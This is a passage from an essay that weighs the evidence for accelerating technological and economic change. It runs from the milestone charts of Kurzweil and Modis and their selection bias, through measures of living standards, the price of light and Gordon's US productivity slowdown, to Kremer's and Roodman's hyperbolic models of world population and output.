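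The ceiling of an S-curve is hard to estimate before growth has slowed. The same chapter repeated a forecast that Internet use outside the United States and the European Union would level off at 33 per cent within ten years, though Modis expected use in poorer countries to rise further eventually. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world's people were online.

Modis's milestone forecasts haven't done much better. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, written about twenty years after the original, Modis noted that the exponential curve had implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. The logistic curve now put the next one around 2033. But Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, already counted AI as a milestone, comparable in importance to the Internet, and expected the next around 2050. AI therefore arrived later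 than the exponential curve implied, but earlier than the logistic curve did. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, still held that the rise in novelty might soon begin to slow. Modis also decides what counts as a milestone, which weakens any test of his forecasts.

### Why the line points at the present

In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the blogger Kevin Drum noted that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before Kurzweil's book came out. Drum extended the line to the month before he was writing and found that great inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

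Kurzweil replied that no one can validly extend a line on such a chart, since a logarithmic scale of years before the present never reaches the future. He said the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. But even that use of the chart has a problem.

People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. The table shows two hypothetical chroniclers, one writing in 2000 and the other in 1500, who each record about three events for each tenfold step back in time.

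| Years before the chronicler | Date, writing in 2000 | Date, writing in 1500 | Years to the next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8000 BC | 8500 BC | 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 3000 BC | 3500 BC | 3,000 |
| 2,000 | about AD 1 | 500 BC | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1000 | 500 | 500 |
| 500 | 1500 | 1000 | 300 |
| 200 | 1800 | 1300 | 100 |
| 100 | 1900 | 1400 | 50 |
| 50 | 1950 | 1450 | 30 |
| 20 | 1980 | 1480 | 10 |
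| 10 | 1990 | 1490 | – |

Each gap between events is 50 or 60 per cent of the time from the earlier event to the chronicler, so the dots form an almost perfect straight line on Kurzweil's axes. If the true rate of change never varied, and one event of equal importance happened every year, the chronicler would have recorded three of the 9,000 events between 10,000 and 1,000 years ago, three of the next 900 and three of the next 90. The line would then come entirely from what the chronicler left out. The chronicler of 1500 gets the same line, but with the gaps shrinking towards 1500.

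The second chronicler's list is easy to fill in with real events. A European writing in 1500 might have listed the Creation, which church chronicles often put around 5200 BC, the founding of Rome (by tradition in 753 BC), the birth of Christ, the fall of Rome in 476, Charlemagne's coronation in 800, the First Crusade in 1096, the Black Death in 1347, the fall of Constantinople in 1453 and Columbus's voyage in 1492. The gaps between these events are roughly 4,400, 750, 480, 320, 300, 250, 110 and 40 years. Someone who trusted this pattern would have expected history to reach its climax within a few decades.

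*The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium by Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, similarly argues that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have shown a singularity about to happen then. This is true only if Franklin chose his own events. If he had used a modern list cut off at his own time, and progress really was accelerating towards the 21st century, the gaps between events would have stopped shrinking well before they reached zero. Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that by a singularity he meant a horizon that people find it difficult to see beyond, not a point of infinity. His reply clarifies the word but doesn't help with the choice of events.

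Modis's list closely matches the imaginary chronicler's, with between two and four events in every tenfold step from the Big Bang to a century ago. A real acceleration could also produce that pattern, and it would be strange if Stone Age people had made thousands of inventions as important as the wheel without leaving a trace. But the straight line would appear with or without a real acceleration, so we can't use it to tell whether there was one.

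### Do independent lists agree?

Kurzweil's defence was that many observers had compiled lists for their own purposes and found the same smooth acceleration. Combining the lists would help if their errors were independent. But the observers would all share a preference for recent and well-documented events, and adding more lists doesn't remove that error.

The lists also cover much less of history than the chart suggests. Only five of the twelve outside lists date any event within the last 10,000 years, which include both farming and industry. Several deal only with fossils, and one is largely a catalogue of extinct primates. The lists often disagree on the dates of events they share. Estimates for the control of fire range from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago. One list dates the invention of writing to 40,000 years ago, and another to 5,000. These differences barely show on a chart where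 each axis spans about ten orders of magnitude.

Some of the lists, taken individually, show no acceleration over long periods. One came from a 1991 symposium at the University of California, Los Angeles, on major events in the history of life. It has animals without backbones at 600 million years ago, fish at 500 million, land plants and animals at 400 million, coal swamps at 300 million, dinosaurs and birds at 200 million, flowering plants at 100 million and humans at 2 million. The gaps stay at about 100 million years, so the events would form a flat line on Kurzweil's axes.

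Sagan's is the only outside list that reaches the 20th century. Its last eleven entries begin with the first dynasties of Egypt and Sumer and are all 400 or 500 years apart. Modis attributes this even spacing to the calendar format. One second of Sagan's year equals nearly 500 years, and Sagan seems to have written an entry for each second. Modis is probably right, which means that a list's format can determine the pace of change it appears to show. The most recent part of the chart, which matters most for any forecast, therefore depends heavily on Modis's own choices.

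### Panov, Korotayev and the singular date

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov drew up a series of milestones from the origin of life to the information revolution, using the historian Igor Diakonov's division of human history into phases. Each phase was about 2.67 times shorter than the one before. Such a series has a singular date, when the gaps shrink to nothing. Korotayev (2017) gives this date as 2004 in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*.

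The social scientist Andrey Korotayev then analysed the milestones that Kurzweil had taken from Modis. He turned each gap into a rate, in transitions per year, and looked for the singular date that gave the best fit. His equation is

rate = 2.054 / x<sup>1.003</sup>,

where x is the number of years before 2029. Since the exponent is almost exactly 1, the rate is about 2 divided by the years remaining. This gives one transition every 50 years in 1929 and one every five years in 2019. In 2026 a change on the scale of the printing press should happen about every year and a half. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), Korotayev pointed out that Kurzweil had missed the shape of his own chart, which is a hyperbola and not an exponential. The curve resembles the one that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted to world population.

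Korotayev's fit has an R² of 0.9989, where 1 would mean that the curve accounts for all the variation in the data. The gaps in the imaginary chroniclers' table fit nearly as well, with an R² of about 0.998. They give a rate of between 1.7 and 2 divided by the years remaining, and one chronicler gets this result with a singular date of 1500. Remembering equal numbers of events per tenfold step would also produce a very close fit, so the fit can't rule out that explanation.

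In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev (2025) refitted Panov's series and got a singular date of 2027, close to the 2029 date from Kurzweil's milestones. He regarded the agreement as a sign of a real regularity in the planet's history. But he took the singular date to mark an inflection point, after which change would gradually slow rather than explode, a view much closer to Modis's than to Kurzweil's. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both series describe the same history from the same vantage point, and their last entries come from the late 20th century. The fitted date has to come after the last entry, and it will usually come soon after.

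### Innovations per person

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre, took 7,200 key innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. He found that innovation per person had peaked in 1873, and that US patents fitted the same model. He estimated that people had already reached 85 per cent of the economically possible level of technology, and would reach 90 per cent in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2038. Nobody knows how to measure that percentage, so his forecast for 2018 could not be checked.

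Much of the decline comes from dividing by population. World population grew more than fourfold between 1873 and 2005, so even if the number of innovations a year had tripled, the rate per person would have fallen by about a third. The total number of innovations matters more for the pace of change, because everyone can use the same idea, as Kremer's model assumes. A falling rate per person does suggest that innovations are becoming harder to find, or that a smaller share of people look for them. Modis (2005) considered the second possibility in *Discussion of Huebner Article*.

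Recency may also affect Huebner's count in the opposite direction. A list of a few dozen world-changing events tends to favour the compiler's own time, but a reference work with thousands of entries may omit recent innovations whose importance isn't yet clear. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* points out that patent figures have a separate problem, because patent law changed a good deal over the period. The article also reports some support for Huebner, a correlation of 0.865 between his index and figures from Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, a survey of eminent people and achievements. But Murray also worked from reference books, and he stopped at 1950 because he thought it too early to judge more recent work.

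Arthur Magazine's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) quotes a critic who complained that Huebner's list of events was arbitrary, with "no basis as a measure of innovation". The same objection could be made to Kurzweil's lists. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, suggested tracking particular capabilities instead, such as the speed of transport, the capacity of data channels and the cost of computation. He noted that only some of these had grown exponentially.

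## Measurements of living conditions and productive power

Following particular capabilities, as Drexler suggests, avoids having to decide which events count as milestones. Researchers have estimated how long people lived, how much energy they used and how long they had to work to get an hour of light, in some cases back to the Stone Age. These measures also separate the number of people from how well each of them lived, whereas total output combines the two.

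### Before and after 1800

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser looked for aspects of human well-being that scholars had estimated back to about 1000 BCE. He worked at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Roodman wrote his study, but published this as a personal project. He found no long records of happiness or the strength of communities, and he gave up trying to estimate how many people were enslaved, which left six measures. His income figures came from the economist Brad DeLong, and his figures for energy and war-making came from Ian Morris, an archaeologist and historian at Stanford.

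| Measure | Basis of the early figures | Before industry | In 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Historians' estimates | 25 to 30 years | About 66 years |
| Income per person, 1990 dollars | DeLong | $90 to $200 | $6,539 |
| People in extreme poverty | Estimates from 1820, extended backwards | Nearly everyone | A minority |
| Energy per person per day | Morris, leading Western region | 20,000 to 32,000 kilocalories | 230,000 kilocalories |
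| War-making capacity | Morris, leading Western region | Under 0.4 points | 250 points |
| People living in a democracy | Ratings from 1800, extended backwards | Almost nobody | More than half |

Almost all of the change came after 1800. Global life expectancy may have varied by only about five years across recorded history before industrialization, and it then rose by about 36 years. Muehlhauser summarized his findings in a companion post, *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*: "Everything was awful for a very long time, and then the industrial revolution happened." The upturn is still visible on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, so the percentage rate of growth must have jumped.

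Disasters had much less impact. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests each killed nearly 10 per cent of the world's people, yet neither had a lasting effect even on world population.

He had much less evidence that conditions were flat before 1800 than that they improved afterwards. For life expectancy and poverty, he drew a slowly rising line to represent what historians generally believe. His source on democracy starts in 1800, so he entered zero for every earlier year. DeLong inferred most early incomes from population growth, and his preferred series also attributes a fourfold rise in income since 1800 to new kinds of goods. That adjustment puts his early incomes far below the $400 that Roodman treats as subsistence. The six lines therefore can't confirm one another for the years before industrialization. The jump itself is secure, because correcting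 any plausible error would not raise the life expectancy of medieval peasants to 60.

Starting in 1000 BCE also leaves out the beginning of farming, which Muehlhauser considered the best candidate for a change of similar size. Farming may not have improved living conditions, however. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, guesses that the quality of life fell noticeably when people took up farming, and adds that very little is known about how it changed between then and industrialization. In *A Farewell to Alms*, Gregory Clark (2007) argues that average welfare, if anything, declined between the Stone Age and 1800, and that unskilled labourers in 1800 would have been better off in a band of hunter-gatherers. If Clark is right, farming greatly increased the population without improving people's lives, and only industry did both.

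### Morris's index of social development

Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, objects that Clark's account leaves out most of what people consume apart from food. An adult who eats much more than 3,000 kilocalories a day for long becomes ill, but consumption of fuel, clothing, houses and tools has no such limit. Counting all of these, Morris estimates that Ice Age foragers each captured about 4,000 kilocalories a day and people in Roman Italy about 31,000. Energy per person in the leading Western region therefore doubled roughly every 4,700 years up to the time of Augustus.

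Energy is one of four components in Morris's index of what he calls social development, a society's ability to get things done. The others are war-making capacity, information technology and organisation, which he measures by the size of the largest city. He wanted to explain why the West came to dominate the world, so at each date he scored the most developed region of the West and of the East. For each component, the region with the higher value in 2000 gets 250 points, and all other scores are proportional to that. Tokyo's 26.7 million people count for 250 points, so a city of 107,000 counts for one.

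| Western score | Energy | Largest city | War-making | Information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 5000 BCE | 8.7 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 8.8 |
| 1 CE | 33.8 | 9.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 43.3 |
| 700 | 27.2 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 28.5 |
| 1800 | 41.4 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50.6 |
| 1900 | 100.3 | 61.8 | 5 | 3.2 | 170.2 |
| 2000 | 250 | 156.4 | 250 | 250 | 906.4 |

Morris concludes that development rose at an increasing rate through most of the past 16,000 years, and that industry was an extreme case of this growth rather than a break with it. His scores only partly support this. The Western total was slightly lower in 1700 than in 1 CE, and the Eastern total rose by about a third over the same period. Morris attributes the long pause to a ceiling of around 30,000 kilocalories per person, which farming societies kept reaching but could not pass until British engineers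 learned to turn heat from coal into motion. Growth that stops at a ceiling looks more like a series of separate stages than a single accelerating curve.

Morris gave the four components equal weight because he saw no reason to favour any of them. Currie (2014), in *Developing Scales of Development*, points out that the weights are equal only in principle. Energy makes up 75 per cent or more of the total for most of history because the other three scores are so small.

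The imbalance reversed in the 20th century. Of the 736 points that the West gained between 1900 and 2000, 492, or two-thirds, came from war-making and information. Whether growth was still accelerating therefore depends on which components are counted. The doubling time of the West's total score fell from 57 years in the 19th century to 41 in the 20th, while that of its energy score fell only from 78 years to 76. The largest city grew more slowly in the 20th century than in the 19th.

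Morris defends the broader index by arguing that people now do much more with each unit of energy. He estimates that war-making capacity rose fiftyfold in the 20th century and information technology eightyfold. Both clearly grew faster than energy use, but there is no natural way to weight them against each other. Morris also tested the effect of errors of 10 and 20 per cent. Errors of that size matter for his comparison of East and West, whose scores were often close, but not for the pace of change, because the Western total has risen eighteenfold since 1800.

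In *The Measure of Civilization*, a talk about his book of the same name, Morris (2013) extended the 20th century's growth rates and found that the two regions would meet in 2103 at about 5,000 points. The 21st century would then bring four times as much change as the whole period since the Ice Age. He called this a linear projection, but it repeats the 20th century's percentage growth. A linear projection would add the same number of points as the 20th century did, taking the West only to about 1,640. Anything that grows fivefold every century adds four times its existing total in the next one, so the fourfold figure follows from a constant growth rate.

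Morris told The Daily Beast, in *Ian Morris's Big Idea* (2013), that the projection was highly unlikely to come true. It would require cities of 140 million people, for example. He also noted that development had collapsed several times, always amid mass migration, epidemics, state failure, famine and climate change, and that a future collapse could involve nuclear weapons.

### The price of light

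An hour of light is much easier to compare across eras than a society's development. The economist William Nordhaus estimated the cost of light since Babylonian times in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994), and made some of the measurements himself. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 9 kilograms of wood over three hours and recorded the glow with a light meter. He then did the same with sesame oil in a Roman lamp.

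The amount of light is an incomplete measure, because people also have to obtain the fuel. Nordhaus therefore calculated how long someone had to work to get 1,000 lumen-hours of light, roughly what a 75-watt incandescent bulb gives off in an hour. The table uses his results as reported by Christopher Ingraham (2017) in an article on the price of light, and by AIER, an American economic research institute.

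| Date | Labour needed for 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|
| Prehistory, wood fire | About 60 hours |
| About 1750 BCE, oil lamp | About 41 hours |
| About 1818 | Over 6 hours |
| About 1883 | 1.1 hours |
| Early 1990s | About half a second |

The last figure comes from Ingraham's comparison. Sixty hours of gathering, chopping and burning wood once produced about an hour of good light, and by the 1990s the same amount of work paid for more than 50 years of it. The amount of light that an hour's work could buy doubled about every 1,300 years from Babylon to 1818, about every 26 years from 1818 to 1883, and then every eight or nine years until the 1990s. The acceleration is much clearer here than in Morris's energy figures. Better lamps can even lower energy use, since a compact fluorescent bulb needs about a quarter of the electricity of an incandescent one.

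Ordinary price indexes miss most of the fall in prices that comes from new inventions. Suppose a dollar buys ten hours of candlelight, and someone invents a lamp that gives a hundred hours of equally bright light for a dollar. Statisticians tracking the price of candles, which is steady, record no change. Once most households have switched, the statisticians replace candles with lamps in the index, but they join the two series so that the replacement doesn't move it. The price of lamps is steady too, so the index stays the same even though light has become ten times cheaper. After three inventions like this, the index would have missed a thousandfold fall in price.

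Nordhaus found that, compared with his own series, traditional indexes overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the start of the 19th century, or 3.6 to 3.9 per cent a year. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so when the index overstates price growth, their estimate of output growth is too low. DeLong's fourfold allowance for new goods is an attempt to correct for this across the economy.

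The correction for the whole economy has to be far smaller than the one for light, because few things have improved as much. A haircut, for example, takes a barber about as long as it did in 1800. Extra light also matters less as people get more of it. A family's first good lamp lets them read or sew after dark, while a fiftieth bulb may make little difference to them. The labour price of light is therefore a good measure of productive power in one industry, but a poor measure of how much daily life has changed.

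Lighting is also approaching a physical limit. An ideal white lamp would give perhaps two or three times as much light per watt as a good LED bulb, so efficiency can provide at most one or two more doublings. Any further doublings would have to come from cheaper electricity, cheaper bulbs or higher wages.

### American homes since 1870

The economist Robert Gordon, whose view of household technology resembled Murphy's, argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that American life changed more from 1870 to 1970 than in any other century, and that nothing since has matched that change.

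In 1870, an American home had no electricity and almost certainly no running water or indoor toilet. People burned wood or coal for heat and used candles or kerosene for light. Someone, usually a woman, carried the water and fuel in and the dirty water and ashes out. By 1940, according to the census, about four-fifths of homes had electric light, seven-tenths had running water and six-tenths had their own flush toilet. More than four-fifths had a radio, and 44 per cent had a mechanical refrigerator. Farms were well behind the cities.

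Today nearly every American home has all of these, and most have air conditioning, several screens and an internet connection. But a family from today could manage in a well-equipped house of 1940. They would miss the air conditioning and the internet and do more washing-up, but the taps, lights, cooker and toilet would work much as they expected. In 1870, the same family would spend much of the day hauling water and fuel and tending fires. A Knowledge at Wharton article on Gordon's book describes his view that recent inventions, though dazzling, don't transform everyday life as the refrigerator and the internal combustion engine did.

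His productivity figures follow a similar course. American output per hour of work grew 1.79 per cent a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.82 per cent from 1920 to 1970, and 1.62 per cent from 1970 to 2014. The doubling time fell from 39 years to 25, then rose to 43. Gordon pays particular attention to growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by growth in labour and capital, which economists use as a rough measure of innovation. It averaged 1.89 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970, but only 0.57 per cent between 1970 and 1994. Computers and the early internet raised it to 1.03 per cent for a decade, then it fell to 0.40 per cent between 2004 and 2014.

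Productivity grew fastest several decades after the main inventions. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but most people benefited only after factories had reorganised around electric motors and cities had laid pipes and cables. Gordon calls the inventions after the American Civil War the Second Industrial Revolution. According to a review by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, he considers its effect on productivity greater and longer-lasting than that of the first.

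Gordon's main explanation for the slowdown is that many of these improvements can happen only once. After a home gets running water, no later improvement to its water supply is as large. Travel likewise sped up from the horse to the jet airliner only once. In *The end of economic growth*, an essay for Prospect, he wrote that progress since 1970 had slowed in food, clothing, housing, transport, health and working conditions. According to The New York Review of Books, he also expects "headwinds" to hold growth below what technology would allow. The main one is rising inequality, which gives more of the gains to people at the top.

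A summary on The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, compares Gordon's book to a murder mystery in which nobody catches the murderer. He shows at length that rapid growth ended, but he is less convincing about why people could not have found new things to improve.

In an earlier paper, *U.S. Economic Growth Since 1870*, Gordon (1999) noted that slow growth after 1972 resembled slow growth in the late 19th century. He suggested that both slow periods might instead be normal, and that economists should explain the 60 fast years in between. If so, US growth rose and fell in one large wave, and anyone who extrapolated in 1950 from the rising half would have been badly wrong.

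The economist Tyler Cowen reached a similar view in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argued that the United States had grown quickly by picking "low-hanging fruit", such as free land, the inventions of the late 19th century and the education of many clever children who would once have left school early. Median family income roughly doubled between 1947 and 1973, but rose by only about a fifth over the next three decades. Cowen was less pessimistic than Gordon about the future and expected new technology to end the stagnation eventually.

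### Whether the statistics miss recent progress

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and Gordon's colleague at Northwestern, thinks Gordon underrates recent technology. He argues that national accounts were a reasonable guide when the economy produced mainly wheat and steel, but handle new goods and services badly. A free map on a phone adds almost nothing to measured output, and reduces it if people stop buying paper maps. Mokyr also expects better scientific instruments and computers to speed up later discoveries, as the telescope and microscope once did.

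People value free services highly. When the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans in 2017 how much they would have to be paid to give up search engines for a year, the median answer was about $17,500. The median for digital maps was about $3,600. These sums are hypothetical, and adding them up would exaggerate the total, because someone who lost one service would rely more on the others. But they are large compared with the advertising revenue that statisticians can count.

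Undercounting explains the slowdown only if it got worse around the time that growth fell. Gordon replies that earlier statistics missed even more. Output figures for 1870 to 1970 largely omit the value of no longer carrying water, and of children surviving because the water was clean. He once asked audiences whether they would rather have only what was invented up to 2002, or have later inventions too but give up running water and indoor toilets. Most people easily chose to keep the plumbing. The question is somewhat unfair, since it compares ten years of invention with plumbing that took generations to build, but an experiment like Brynjolfsson's would surely also show that people value toilets very highly.

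Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, tested in another way whether unmeasured output explains the slowdown. In 2017 he calculated that if American productivity had not slowed after 2004, output would have been close to $3 trillion a year higher by 2015. Most estimates of the uncounted value of the internet came to a fraction of that. If the missing output were digital, productivity should also have slowed more in countries where digital technology made up a larger part of the economy, but it had not. Statisticians therefore probably miss a good deal of recent progress, but not enough to explain the slowdown.

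American output per hour grew about 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019, and roughly 2 per cent a year from then until late 2025. The later rate is about the average since the Second World War and still well below the 2.8 per cent of 1920 to 1970. A few years are too short to establish a new trend, especially when they include a pandemic during which many low-productivity businesses closed and then reopened.

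### When daily life changed fastest

Life expectancy data support Gordon's argument and don't depend on price indexes. Life expectancy in the United States rose from about 47 years in 1900 to 71 in 1970, or more than three years per decade. It has since risen to about 79, or one and a half years per decade. Yet American output per person more than doubled between 1970 and 2014. Output can keep growing at a steady percentage while each doubling changes home life, transport and medical care less than the one before.

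Daily life in the United States may have changed fastest a lifetime ago. Florida's traveller from the 1950s would still notice large changes since then in families and workplaces, and the price of computing fell faster after 1970 than almost any price before it. But anyone who expects everyday life to change faster after human-level AI because change has always sped up in the past has to explain why it seems to have slowed over the last half-century in the richest large country.

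The fastest change in living conditions came later for most of humanity. In 1990 about three in ten people had no electricity, but by the early 2020s fewer than one in ten lacked it. In China, hundreds of millions of people moved from villages without running water to city flats with washing machines and broadband within about forty years, a change that took Americans a century. These migrants adopted many inventions that Americans already had by 1970, so their experience is better evidence of how fast technology can spread than of how fast people can invent it.

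## World population and output as one accelerating curve

Living conditions hardly changed for thousands of years and then improved abruptly, but the total size of the human economy grew more smoothly. Population, and total output with it, mostly kept growing through the millennia when ordinary people got no richer, and it mostly grew faster as it got larger. If one formula describes this growth from the end of the Ice Age to the present, we can extend it to forecast future growth. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) is the most careful attempt to do this. Roodman posted the paper, which is the technical basis for his essay on the human trajectory, on arXiv in May 2026.

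### Building the long series

The few surviving ancient censuses come mainly from China and Rome. For other places, historians estimate population from how many people a given way of farming could feed. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones compiled this evidence in their *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and both Kremer and Roodman rely on it for 10,000 BCE to the late Middle Ages. Roodman quotes their statement that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Scholars' estimates of world population rarely differ by more than about 30 per cent, but this is partly because they copied and adjusted one another's figures.

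For earlier dates, researchers multiply a guessed population density by a guessed area. In 1960, the ecologist Edward Deevey published an estimate of one million people for 300,000 BCE, based on 0.012 people per square kilometre across 85 million square kilometres. It isn't clear that anyone has improved on it. The anthropologist Kenneth Weiss later put the early human population at half a million, but Roodman redid the multiplication and got nearly ten million. Weiss accepted that his paper probably contained an error.

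To estimate output from population, economists need a figure for income per person. The usual figure for subsistence, $400, comes from Angus Maddison, who also estimated world output for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and at increasingly frequent dates after that. DeLong, whose income figures Muehlhauser used, took a different approach to estimate income as far back as a million years ago. He found that between the early 1800s and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and on Malthusian grounds he applied this relationship to the population growth rates of earlier periods.

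Roodman dropped DeLong's method because it takes a relationship from a time when people were escaping subsistence and applies it to a time when almost nobody had. Its results also didn't match the estimates Maddison later published for the same dates. Maddison estimated that average income fell slightly between 1 and 1000 CE and then rose by a quarter by 1500, while DeLong's method gave a rise of more than a fifth in the first thousand years and very little in the next five hundred. Roodman instead set average income at $400 for 10,000 BCE, used Maddison's figures where they existed, and filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. One drawback is that income per person in Roodman's series falls in the 1300s because population does, whereas historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer.

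The table shows how long his gross world product (GWP) series took to double, on average, in each period.

| Period | GWP at the start, billions of 1990 dollars | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1.6 | 15,000 years |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 2.0 | 1,160 years |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 22 | 550 years |
| 1–1000 | 78 | 1,630 years |
| 1000–1500 | 120 | 420 years |
| 1500–1820 | 274 | 220 years |
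| 1820–1913 | 741 | 49 years |
| 1913–1950 | 2,767 | 39 years |
| 1950–1973 | 5,318 | 14 years |
| 1973–2000 | 16,009 | 22 years |
| 2000–2019 | 36,806 | 19 years |

GWP reached $73.6 trillion in 2019, after doubling about 15.5 times. About 8.9 of those doublings happened in the 11,800 years before 1820, and the other 6.6 in the 199 years after. Doubling times fell in most periods, but they tripled in the first millennium CE and have been longer since 1973 than in the quarter-century before.

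The early figures are rough. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) uses Maddison's totals for the year 1 of 231 million people and $102.5 billion in output. That output is nearly a third higher than Roodman's $78.4 billion, mainly because Maddison preferred higher estimates for Asia. The gap is small, at two-fifths of one doubling out of 15.5. Errors could be much larger for still earlier dates, but archaeologists have ways of checking those figures.

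### The equation

The simplest formula for growth that speeds up with size is

growth rate = s × y<sup>B</sup>,

where y is the size of the population or economy, s is a constant, and B says how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If B is 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy ten times as large grows ten times as fast. If B is 0.55, it grows about three and a half times as fast.

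For any B above 0, the size at date t is

y = [Bs(T − t)]<sup>−1/B</sup>.

The quantity in square brackets shrinks to zero as t approaches T, and y becomes infinite at T. This happens for every B above 0. Substituting the solution into the first equation shows that the growth rate on any date is 1 / (B × years left until T). If B is 1, for example, a population growing at 2 per cent a year is 50 years from T.

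Von Foerster and his colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, were the first to show how well this equation fits world population. They started from the fact that two isolated halves of an exponentially growing population grow as fast as the whole, so exponential growth requires no contact between people. But people compete for land, which slows growth, and copy one another's inventions, which speeds it up. Von Foerster's group fitted the equation to 2,000 years of population estimates and found B close to 1. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) gives their formula as about 180 billion divided by the number of years left before 2026. The formula gives 1.4 billion people for 1900, when there were nearly 1.6 billion. For the year 1 it gives about 90 million, roughly half of Roodman's figure.

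Kremer extended the population series back a million years, using Deevey's figures for the earliest dates. He compared the growth rate between each pair of dates with the population at the start. His theory predicted that the growth rate would be proportional to population, which means an exponent B of 1. He estimated B at 1.03, and at 1.22 when he left out the years after 1960.

The exponent B seems to be about half as large for output as for population. *A Compact Mathematical Model* suggests why. It found that, up to 1973, each person's output above subsistence rose roughly in proportion to population, so total output rose with the square of population. If population grows as 1/(T − t), output then grows as 1/(T − t)<sup>2</sup>, which is the solution above with B = 0.5.

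### Kremer's isolated regions

A close fit to a world total doesn't show that more people caused faster invention, because anything else that rose through history would fit too. Kremer therefore looked for places that had stopped sharing ideas. When the last Ice Age ended, rising seas cut the Americas off from Asia and separated mainland Australia, Tasmania and the much smaller Flinders Island from one another. If people in all these places started with similar tools, and larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have advanced faster. They should also have fed more people per square kilometre by about 1500, before European ships reconnected the regions.

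The results mostly agreed with the prediction. By Kremer's figures, the Old World had nearly five people per square kilometre, the Americas about one for every three square kilometres, and mainland Australia about one for every forty. Estimates for Tasmania are too loose to show whether its density was above or below the mainland's, but Tasmanians lacked tools that mainland Australians had, such as boomerangs and spear-throwers. The people of Flinders Island died out thousands of years after the sea surrounded them.

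This is better evidence for the mechanism than another curve fitted to world population, but there are only five cases, and they differ in much more than size. Most of Australia is too dry for farming, and the Old World had most of the large animals that people could domesticate. Kremer's estimate of about 14 million people in the Americas is far below many later estimates. A figure of 55 million would roughly quadruple the Americas' population density but still leave them in second place.

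Roodman considered fitting his model to separate continents, since each would have been an independent test before 1500, but decided that the data wouldn't support it. McEvedy and Jones give figures for the Americas at only seven dates up to 1500, and Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that its curve is nearly the same as the world's.

### Adding chance to the curve

A historical shock can affect growth for a long time. A plague that halves the population leaves fewer people to invent things, so later growth is slower. Kremer's method leaves out these lasting effects because it treats the error in each interval as a separate addition to a smooth curve. The problem is worse when the intervals are uneven, and in Roodman's data they range from nine years to 5,000.

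Roodman instead wrote an equation for how output changes at each instant. Output grows through reinvestment, following the formula above, and shrinks a little as equipment wears out and people forget skills. It also moves randomly up or down. He borrowed the mathematics from finance, where similar equations describe interest rates and share prices. From any starting value, the equation gives the probability of each value at any later date. He chose the values of B, s and the other constants that made the actual sequence of GWP figures most probable. To check the method, he generated artificial histories with a known B and estimated B from them. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 with his method and 0.136 with Kremer's.

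His preferred estimate of B for GWP is 0.55. In half the histories simulated from 2019, GWP reaches infinity by 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. That range reflects imprecision in the fit but not the chance that the equation is wrong. The table lists his preferred result first, then the results with other data.

| Data | B | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, about one figure a decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
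| GWP from 10,000 BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, about one figure a decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Population from 10,000 BCE | 0.56 | 2175 |
| Income per person from 10,000 BCE | 1.70 | 2028 |

Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the projected date of infinite GWP. When Roodman divided or multiplied the earliest figures by 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, the median stayed between 2043 and 2050. The treatment of recent decades matters far more. He prefers one figure a decade because yearly figures include short-term ups and downs that could bias B downwards. This is a reasonable choice, but using yearly figures would delay the median by 26 years. When he ended the series in 2000, the median was 2031, so adding the next 19 years of data moved it 16 years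 later.

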